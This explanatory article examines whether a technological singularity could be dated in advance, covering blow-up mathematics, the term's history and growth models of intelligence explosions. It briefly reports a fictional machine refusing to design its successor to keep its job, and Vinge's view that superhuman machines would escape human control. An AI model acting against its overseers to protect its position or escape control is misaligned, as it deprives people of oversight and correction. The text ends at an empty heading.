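# Can the date of a technological singularity be known in advance? The mathematics and the metaphor

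## What "singularity" means in mathematics and in talk about AI

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which machines more intelligent than people take over technological progress and drive it faster than people can follow. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. In the most familiar kind, the function's value grows without bound. Some writers keep this mathematical meaning and define the technological singularity as intelligence growing without bound at a finite date, while others use the term much more loosely. Whether anyone could know the date in advance depends a good deal on the definition.

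### Two kinds of growth

A function is a rule that gives one output for each allowed input. Here the input is time, written t, and the output is the size of something that grows, such as a population, an economy or a score for machine ability. The functions 2^t and 1/(1 − t) both equal 1 when t = 0. The arithmetic is the same whether t is measured in years or centuries.

| t | 2^t | 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
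| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no value |
| 10 | 1,024 | no meaning as a size |

The middle column shows exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. Here the quantity doubles once per unit of time. By t = 100 it has 31 digits, but it is still finite, as it is at every later date.

The right-hand column shows hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth. These intervals add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t = 1. At t = 1 the formula has no value, because it would require dividing by zero. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply as it approaches the vertical line at t = 1 but never touches it. Mathematicians call such a line a vertical asymptote. After t = 1 the formula gives negative numbers (−1 at t = 2), which make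 no sense for a population or an economy, so it can describe growth only before t = 1.

A curve "becomes infinite" at a date if it passes every finite level before then, so infinity does not have to be a value. The hyperbolic curve passes one million at t = 0.999999, and it passes a trillion and every other finite level before t = 1. This is called a finite-time singularity, or blow-up, and that date is the blow-up date, t*. (The general form of the rule is 1/(t* − t), with t* = 1 in the table.) The exponential also passes a million just before t = 20 and a trillion just before t = 40, but there is no date by which it has passed every finite level.

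Speed alone does not distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. A steeper exponential, 1000^t, multiplies by a thousand in each unit of time and stays above the hyperbolic curve until about t = 0.999. For most of that time, an observer would think the exponential was the explosive one. Yet at t = 1 the exponential equals exactly 1,000 and keeps growing, while the hyperbolic curve no longer has a finite value.

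### How the word reached technology

Discussions of the technological singularity usually start with one sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician, about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these suggested the approach of some "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention thinking machines, a growth law or a date. Because it is a paraphrase, it is also unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity".

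"Essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of functions of complex numbers. It means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. This is wilder behaviour than that of 1/(1 − t), which simply goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Ulam probably did not intend anything so exact. On the next page of the obituary, he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his political forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from the same branch of mathematics and clearly a figure of speech.

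The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that later writers attached to the word. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a machine good enough to design a better one would set off an "explosion", after which people could hand all problems of science and technology over to machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the better-known version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever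 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good answered two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that a machine with the intelligence of a man would be pointless, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

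Good did not use the word "singularity" in his argument, and he gave no numbers. He did not specify how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each round of design would take (the generation time). Depending on those two quantities, the loop he called an "explosion" could blow up at a finite date, grow exponentially, or make smaller and smaller gains and level off.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, joined the word to the mechanism. He later recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, and his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the piece's prediction that once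 people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a passage as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

That comparison comes from physics, where the idealised centre of a black hole has infinite density. Vinge used the black hole because no one could see into it, not for its infinite density. He complained, as a novelist, that nobody could write a realistic story about an interstellar future any more, and that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

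The longer statement is Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It defines the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded" and a different reality takes over. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered the arrival of superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. He also quoted Good's argument, and thought Good had described the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Vinge expected each generation of minds to create more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and then called the process "an exponential runaway". The two descriptions fit together poorly because shrinking intervals are characteristic of the hyperbolic column in the table, although intervals can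 also shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. The difference doesn't affect the paper's argument, because Vinge was not proposing a growth law.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much wider public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he quotes Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own words and takes from it the idea that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits an exponential, a hyperbola and many other curves. Kurzweil then correctly explains the mathematical term using the function 1/x, which exceeds every finite limit as x approaches zero.

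Kurzweil explains the mathematical meaning of "singularity" but does not apply it to the technological singularity, which he describes as "a future period" of extremely rapid change. From a mathematical point of view, he writes, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". The chapter's figures are finite too. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, he estimates, the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil also finds "double" exponential growth in some technologies, where the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. This growth is super-exponential, so it eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but it has a finite value at every date.

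### Three meanings

By 2005, then, people were using one word for at least three different things.

Taken literally, "singularity" means a finite-time singularity, in which some quantity becomes infinite, as in the right-hand column of the table. The date, t*, is a property of a growth law. Anyone who uses the word this way needs to explain what the quantity is and why it should follow that law. None of the four authors above did, and Kurzweil expressly denied that anything becomes infinite.

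Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight. He chose the word, in a quotation that Elon University reproduces, because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." This usage can be called the "event-horizon reading," after the surface around a black hole from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. (The surface and the singularity are different places, and the critical essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* complains that descriptions of the idea are inconsistent about which is meant.) The limit would not require any quantity to become infinite, only that the new minds be far enough above human ones. *Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, supports this reading by arguing that a person who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence too.

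Kurzweil uses "singularity" to describe very fast change. This is the least demanding of the three usages and the hardest to assign a date to, because an exponential curve has no special point. Shifting 2^t ten units to the left gives the same curve multiplied by 1,024, and with the vertical axis relabelled to match, the two graphs are identical. The "knee" where such a curve seems to turn upward moves with the scale of the graph. To date this kind of singularity, someone therefore has to choose what level of speed or ability counts as enough.

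Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an earlier and well-known classification, instead divides the subject into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict "with fair precision" when new technologies will arrive. The Event Horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since only someone who played at its level could know where it would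 move. The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Yudkowsky belonged, descends from Good. Its core claim is that there is a feedback loop in which smarter minds get better at making minds smarter. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process has produced superintelligence.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to the year 2099 contradicts the Event Horizon school, which allows no such predictions, and also the Intelligence Explosion school, which expects progress to leave the old trend once machines do the work. The strong forms of the first two schools are nearly opposite on whether future events can be dated, though both schools call their subject the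 singularity.

This scheme leaves out the literal meaning, in which a quantity becomes infinite. Even in the strong claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, the ascent creates superintelligence "before it hits physical limits", which implies a ceiling. *The Singularity is Nonsense* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also found three meanings of the word, none of which involves infinity: extremely fast technological development, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which almost nothing can be predicted.

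### The finite-knowledge argument

One argument about forecasting nevertheless starts from the literal meaning and arrives at a meaning close to Vinge's. If a singularity is intelligence growing without bound at a finite date, then no finite mind could grasp what exists at that date. Present human knowledge is finite, so by this argument nobody can forecast when the singularity will come or what will follow it.

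The conclusion contains two claims that need separate treatment. The date claim is that people cannot know in advance when the singularity will happen. The content claim is that they cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

Good and Vinge both accepted something near the content claim but rejected the date claim. Good expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way" and asked, of the principles that later machines would use, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In the same paper he judged it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge also thought we could not know what would follow superhuman intelligence, but he gave a range of years for its arrival. Both were dating the first machine of a certain ability, not a moment at which anything becomes infinite.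 The opposite combination is just as coherent. A geologist may have a fair idea of what a large earthquake on a known fault would do to the city above it without knowing what year it will happen.

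## Which growth laws reach infinity at a finite date

On the literal reading, the date of a singularity comes out of a growth law. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion use one family of laws, in which the speed of improvement depends only on how capable AI already is:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

In the equation dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), A is the capability of AI measured on a numerical scale, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^ε, which works like the interest rate on a savings account. If the growth exponent, ε, is zero, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the rate rises as A rises. If ε is negative, the rate falls as A rises, and growth is slower than any exponential.

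### Solving for the date

To find A at each date, first collect everything that involves A on one side:

A^(−1−ε) dA = k dt

Then add up (integrate) both sides from the start, when t = 0 and A = A₀, to some later time t:

(A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = kt

Rearranging gives

A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − εkt

For positive ε, the left side is 1/A^ε, which gets smaller as A gets bigger. According to the right side, it falls in a straight line from a finite starting height, losing εk in each unit of time. Anything that falls at constant speed from a finite height reaches zero on a definite date, and 1/A^ε can reach zero only if A becomes infinite. Setting the right side to zero therefore gives the blow-up date:

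t* = 1/(εkA₀^ε)

When ε = 0, the second step would divide by zero. The original equation then gives A = A₀e^(kt), which is finite at every date.

With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, A always starts out growing at 10% a year.

| ε | First doubling (years) | Second doubling (years) | Blow-up date (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 100 |
| 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | none |

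Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before it, which is half as long when ε = 1 and 93% as long when ε = 0.1. When this ratio is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so any positive ε produces a blow-up. But the last two rows are hard to tell apart early on. After ten years A has reached 2.87 when ε = 0.1 and 2.72 when ε = 0, although only the first curve becomes infinite, after a century.

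The Oxford researcher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the exponent an economic meaning by tracing it to a standard model of how research produces ideas. In that model, progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which allows for duplicated work, and on A^(1−β), where a positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they use computing power, the effective number of researchers is the amount of computing power times A. With computing power held fixed, progress then depends on A^(1+λ−β), so ε = λ − β. There is a blow-up if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work. Strictly speaking, the supply of AI labour is what becomes infinite in this model, so Ord suggests "labour explosion"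 as a more precise name than "intelligence explosion".

### Two early models

Solomonoff, one of the first people to study machine learning, published an early model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and supposed that people would build enough intelligent machines to match all the world's computer scientists. With twice as many researchers at work, the next halving would take two years.

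Ord gives a simple version in which machines do all the research. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time elapsed is 2 years, then 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. In the notation above, this is ε = 1 with k = 0.25 per year.

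Solomonoff's own equations kept the human scientists and added a budget. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machines. The community grows at the speed Rx, and the growth rate of x is proportional to c. Combining the two gives a growth law for c with a c² term, so for large c it behaves like ε = 1. In this model, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R, and only stopping the spending altogether prevents this. If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys enough computing power to match the human community, the blow-up takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half.

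Solomonoff put dollar figures on the middle case. He guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million forty years later, around 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would put what he called the "infinity point" at about 2036. He did not expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its falling cost had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years to 2036.

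In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how strong the feedback had to be. He let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as computer speeds had done for decades. If computers do the work, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, V reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec judged V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker assumptions. With V = W, growth is only exponential, but with V = W², V again reaches infinity at a finite date. He had expected no such singularity in the range between those two, and he could not find exactly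 where the change occurs.

Four years later, Moravec (2003) gave a much better answer in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n, which means ε = 1/n. With k and the starting value both set to 1, the solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Making n larger weakens the feedback and delays the date, but every finite n still gives a date. The curve becomes the ordinary exponential e^t only in the limit of infinite n, where the exponent is exactly 1.

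### Faster than exponential, with no date

Within this family, then, every law that outruns all exponentials also has a blow-up date. That is a peculiarity of using powers of A. To see why, Ord replaces kA^(1+ε) with any function f(A) that stays positive from A₀ upwards, and asks how long the whole climb takes. Where the speed of climbing is f(A), a small rise dA takes the time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from A₀ to infinity gives

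t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at that date; otherwise it never does. Putting kA^(1+ε) into the integral gives 1/(εkA₀^ε), the formula above.

If f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, A eventually overtakes every exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises. Under this law log A itself grows exponentially, so A squares itself every 0.69 units of time. It goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many of these equal intervals, and so an infinite amount of time.

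The doubling times show the same thing. Going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 units of time, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41, and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units, which shrinks towards zero too slowly for the sum to be finite. The first thousand doublings take 6.9 units, and the first million take 13.8.

Moravec had come across this region too. His x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, the kind of growth that Kurzweil thought he saw in some technologies, while squaring the bracket makes growth reach infinity at a finite date again. Other laws lie even closer to the edge without reaching infinity at a finite date, such as A log A log(log A), which gives a triple exponential. A log A is not an absurd law for research. Ord gives the example of A AI researchers who learn a little from one another's work, so that each one's productivity rises slightly, in proportion to the logarithm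 of the population. But he regards the region as narrow, since growth drops out of it if ideas get even slightly harder to find.

A curve's current height does not show whether it will blow up. With f(A) = e^A and a starting value of A = 0, the curve becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.999999 it has reached only 13.8, while the hyperbola in the previous section's table has reached a million.

### Improvement in rounds

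All these laws treat progress as continuous, but in Good's argument it comes in rounds, with each machine designing a better one. Ord finds that this changes the mathematics a great deal.

Suppose a round takes one year and adds A² to capability, starting from A = 1. The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the version with rounds is at 2. The version with rounds never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Its doubling time still falls towards zero, from 0.63 years in the jump from 2 to 6 to 0.18 years in the jump from 42 to 1,806. With rounds of fixed length, every law that is super-exponential or explosive in continuous time becomes super-exponential without a blow-up.

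If each round of improvement is finite, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds are completed by then. Whether that happens depends on how fast the generation time, the length of one round, shrinks. Ord compares two patterns. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a year, so the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. In the other, the nth round takes 1/2^n of a year, so the rounds last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

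The rounds shrink toward zero in both sequences. The halving rounds add up to one year, just as the doublings of the hyperbolic curve added up to 1, but the 1/n rounds have no finite sum. A third plus a quarter is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The total therefore passes any date eventually, though it grows very slowly, and a million rounds take only about 14.4 years.

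Ord turns this into a theorem with two conditions. Capability has a blow-up date exactly when both the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound as the rounds go on. The second condition is weak. Adding 1 in every round satisfies it, and so does adding only 1/n in the nth round.

He illustrates the theorem with two extreme processes. The first would worry people living through it more, but only the second reaches infinity at a finite date. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. In the second, the nth round is very slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about a hundred years, but one year before that it has reached only about 460.

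A blow-up therefore depends mostly on rounds getting shorter, and physical processes make them hard to shorten. Ord estimates that some of the loops through which AI could improve AI take decades, such as designing a successor to the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips. Others take months, such as improving the main training run of a new model. A few take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model and feeds it tasks, but that software is only a small part of what makes an AI system better, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, ranks the loops similarly, with software the shortest and chip production the longest because it requires new factories. AI can speed up many of these steps, but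 a blow-up would require the whole round to become shorter than a day, then shorter than a second, and so on without end, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

### A fixed delay

Waiting for a whole new generation is not essential to the argument. Progress might be continuous but take some time to feed back into research, because a company has to train, test and deploy a better system before anyone can use it to do research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out what such a lag does. They take the model of research described above and let the AI workforce at time t depend on capability at the earlier time t − D, where D is the deployment delay:

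dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

Here c and k are constants, and k now converts capability into effective researchers. If D = 0 and λ > β, this is the familiar law with ε = λ − β, and it blows up. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay above zero prevents blow-up for all positive λ and β.

The proof goes forward one delay at a time. Writing B for A^β turns the equation into one in which the speed of B depends only on the past:

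dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^(λ/β)

where C collects the constants. Suppose D is three months. During the first three months, the right side depends only on the capability that existed before the start, which is known and finite. B therefore rises by a finite amount. During the next three months, the right side depends on the stretch just completed, which is also finite, and so on. At no point does B have anything infinite to draw on. However short D is, any date is only a finite number of steps away.

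Growth with a delay is still very fast. If λ is greater than β, in the long run log A is multiplied by λ/β in each delay period D, so A grows as a double exponential. If λ is twice β, A roughly squares every D. As an illustration, Li and colleagues use a three-month delay and a ratio of 1.386, for which log A doubles about every 6.4 months. They also prove that A does not blow up in a version of the model where improvements of equal size arrive at random moments.

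The theorem requires all of the extra research labour to pass through the delay. It would not apply if some improvements also took effect at once, through a second channel strong enough to produce a blow-up by itself, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that they do not cover that case. The theorem also relies on the assumption that β is positive. If ideas became easier to find as A rose, the undelayed factor A(t)^(1−β) would have an exponent above 1 and could produce a blow-up without the new researchers. Finally, the delay has to stay above some minimum. Ord points out that a delay that shrinks to zero fast enough makes a blow-up possible again. Both results depend on how many times an improvement can go round the loop before a given date.

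Delay also limits the speed of feedback in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), which models whether a small extra improvement in AI grows or dies away over successive development cycles. Its reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, the extra improvement grows, but in each delay period it can be multiplied by at most that number. If the number is 2 and the delay is half a year, the extra improvement can double at most once every six months. More staff and computers bring the system closer to that limit, but only a shorter development cycle raises it.

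### A rise, a faster exponential, and a plateau

If generation times can shrink a long way but not to zero, growth should pass through several stages. Ord begins with the exponential growth that human researchers produce on their own. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shorten and the growth rate rises, so growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time nears its minimum, growth settles into a new exponential, much steeper than the first, if each round still improves A by about the same percentage. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

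A made-up example shows how closely the early part of this path can resemble a blow-up. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, each later round is 10% shorter than the last, and every round raises A by 20%. With no minimum length, the rounds add up to 120 months, and A becomes infinite after ten years. Now suppose that no round can take less than one month. This minimum first affects the 25th round. The first 24 rounds take a little over nine years, during which A grows about eightyfold, and every measurement of A and of the length of the rounds is the same in both cases. At the ten-year mark, when A would be infinite without the minimum, it is about 410 times its starting value and doubling every 3.8 months.

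That is still a drastic change from the first year, when A grew by only 20%. Ord stresses that the lack of a blow-up date is no reason for calm. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get a decade's worth of progress every year.

Burtsev's simulations, which build in a ceiling on capability, also show that a transition can be abrupt without anything in the model heading for infinity. Without feedback, the step from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with broad human-level competence) to superintelligence takes 72 years. With the strongest feedback he tries, it takes less than half a year, and progress then slows as it nears the ceiling. These durations are not forecasts, because the inputs are assumptions chosen to show the range of behaviour.

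### Why rising growth rates are not enough

Someone watching AI from the outside is most likely to notice the growth rate, but a rising growth rate doesn't by itself imply a blow-up. The rate has to become infinite within a finite time. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting value after a year and about three trillion times after two, but it is finite on every date because its growth rate rises only linearly. A reader of the economic models would mistake this super-exponential growth for hyperbolic growth and expect a blow-up.

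More months of data would not settle whether there is a blow-up, because the blow-up integral runs to infinity. Changing f(A) over any finite range, while keeping it above zero, adds or removes only a finite amount of time, so it can move the date of a blow-up but cannot create or remove one. Every record of past progress covers a finite range of A, so whether there is a blow-up depends entirely on how f(A) behaves beyond that range. To get a date from the record, a forecaster has to assume that the same law continues to hold there.

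Ord would still count it as some evidence for an explosion if measurements showed that doubling A more than doubled the speed of progress over the observed range. He calls such evidence limited, especially because measures of AI capability are noisy and the behaviour near the borderline depends on very fine differences. Growth rates are also an unreliable sign of the feedback itself. Burtsev notes that a large increase in money or computing power can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, while a loop that has only just started to amplify itself may look like ordinary progress for some time. Ord suggests watching the generation time directly, including how far it could still fall, and proposes that governments consider requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of training take.

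## Whether the word should be taken literally

A growth law with a positive ε has a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but most people who predict a technological singularity have no such law in mind. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh contrasted 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at t = 1, with 2^t, which has none, and noted that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Walsh called this a quibble and kept the word for the point at which a machine becomes able to redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially.

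The physicist Richard Jones raised the same objection on his blog, Soft Machines, in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, and explained what would have to change. Engineers who make a device 20% better every year would have to keep raising the percentage, without limit. Jones didn't find this absurd, since faster computers help people design better chips. But better chips are also harder to design, and during the Industrial Revolution the rate of progress rose and then settled at a higher level. (Strictly, even a percentage that rises for ever is not enough, as the law A log A showed.)

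The objection applies to Kurzweil, who wrote that growth rates would stay finite, but not to Solomonoff, Moravec or the recent economic models, whose equations do reach infinity at a finite date. AI might still follow a law that justifies the word "singularity", even if many people who use it mean something else. Walsh also objected that exponential growth becomes a straight line if intelligence is plotted on a logarithmic scale. This second objection is more serious, because a change of scale can sometimes remove an infinity too.

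### No date on an exponential is special

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, used the absence of a singularity in exponential growth to argue against the whole idea. His essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* appeared in 2006 on his website, The Technium. On an ordinary chart, the right-hand end of an exponential looks almost vertical wherever the chart stops, because the latest doubling always accounts for half the height. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Franklin died in 1790, but the argument holds for anyone alive in 1800. For Kelly, the singularity is therefore always near and never comes. When he reposted the essay 20 years later, he added a note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion".

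Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same observation in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) without drawing Kelly's conclusion. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but he still called it a singularity, one that happens "bit by bit".

Kelly also used a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots major events in evolution and technology against how long ago they happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line heading towards the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present day, where it seemed to show a singularity happening now.

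Kelly was wrong to read the straight line as exponential growth, which gives a straight line only when the time axis is linear. With both axes logarithmic, a line at 45 degrees means the wait for the next event is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present. If the fraction is a half, events happen 8 years ago, then 4, 2, 1 and half a year ago, and infinitely many of them fit in before today. This is hyperbolic growth, and it blows up at whatever date the chart's maker counts back from. Counting back from a date a century earlier would noticeably move only the last few points, but it would move the blow-up to that date.

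Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called extending the line into the future "utterly invalid". Each step along a logarithmic time axis divides the remaining time by ten, from 100 years ago to 10, to 1, to a tenth, so the line never reaches the present, let alone the future. He said the chart showed only that major changes had been coming faster.

Kurzweil conceded the main point, agreeing that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". But he denied that this makes it meaningless, and gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew eightfold from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew eightfold from 10 million to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one changed society.

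This is a good answer to the objection that nothing special can happen on a smooth curve, but it doesn't supply a date. The Arpanet became important at a certain size because of facts the curve doesn't show, such as how many people there were to connect.

Others have also given up the idea of a single moment. The title of roboticist Rodney Brooks's keynote at the 2007 Singularity Summit presented the singularity as a period, not an event, according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*. The computer scientist Nick Szabo asked why, in that case, anyone should call it a singularity. His question applies equally to Kurzweil's "future period" and to the July 2026 announcements by Altman and Elon Musk that we are "in" the singularity, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

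### The edge of a black hole and its centre

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, "not to a point of infinity", and that discussions of infinity are therefore irrelevant. He added that seeing past the horizon is "difficult rather than impossible", because the faint radiation that black holes give off may carry information about what is inside. He also thought people could reason about the world after the singularity, just as they can reason about the inside of a black hole without seeing it.

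Writers disagree about where the word came from. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) traces it to black holes, while *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says Vinge took it from mathematics. Both origins have some support. Ulam's obituary of von Neumann uses the mathematical term "essential singularity", and Vinge's 1983 article refers to the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil also compared the singularity to a black hole, but he wrote of its edge.

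According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of space and time becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole, but nothing measurable becomes infinite at the horizon. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post on her blog Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder explains that some quantities in the equations do become infinite at the horizon, which confused many people at first, but that they don't correspond to anything an observer could measure. Kurzweil made a smaller mistake when he told Kelly that densities at the horizon are finite but large, since they need not be large. *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a ball of ordinary water with a couple of hundred million times the mass of the sun, which would lie inside its own horizon.

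The same entry describes what happens when someone falls into a black hole while flashing a light at every tick of her watch. A distant observer receives the flashes at longer and longer intervals and never sees her cross the horizon. She seems to slow down and freeze just outside it. The woman herself sees her watch run normally and notices nothing unusual as she crosses. She couldn't locate the horizon with any combination of measurements made around her, because its position depends on the black hole's whole future, including anything that falls in later.

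In this comparison, people living through a technological singularity are like the woman who falls in and feels no jolt, so it gives no support to the expectation that the singularity will be obvious when it arrives. Kelly had argued something similar without the physics. He imagined a caveman telling his friends around the fire that they are all talking, using words, while the friends have no idea what he means. Kelly thought the change to language was gradual for those who went through it and visible only afterwards. Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon", but nobody falling into a black hole could know that from what they saw around them.

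Hossenfelder points out that a person who stays outside a horizon cannot see in, but a person who jumps in can see what is there. A horizon therefore limits what people can know before they cross it. This would support the content claim, that nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards, but not the date claim. An astronomer outside a black hole can work out how long a falling object's own clock will run before the object crosses the horizon. We can't learn from the physics of black holes whether superhuman minds would create any such limit.

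### What an infinity tells a physicist

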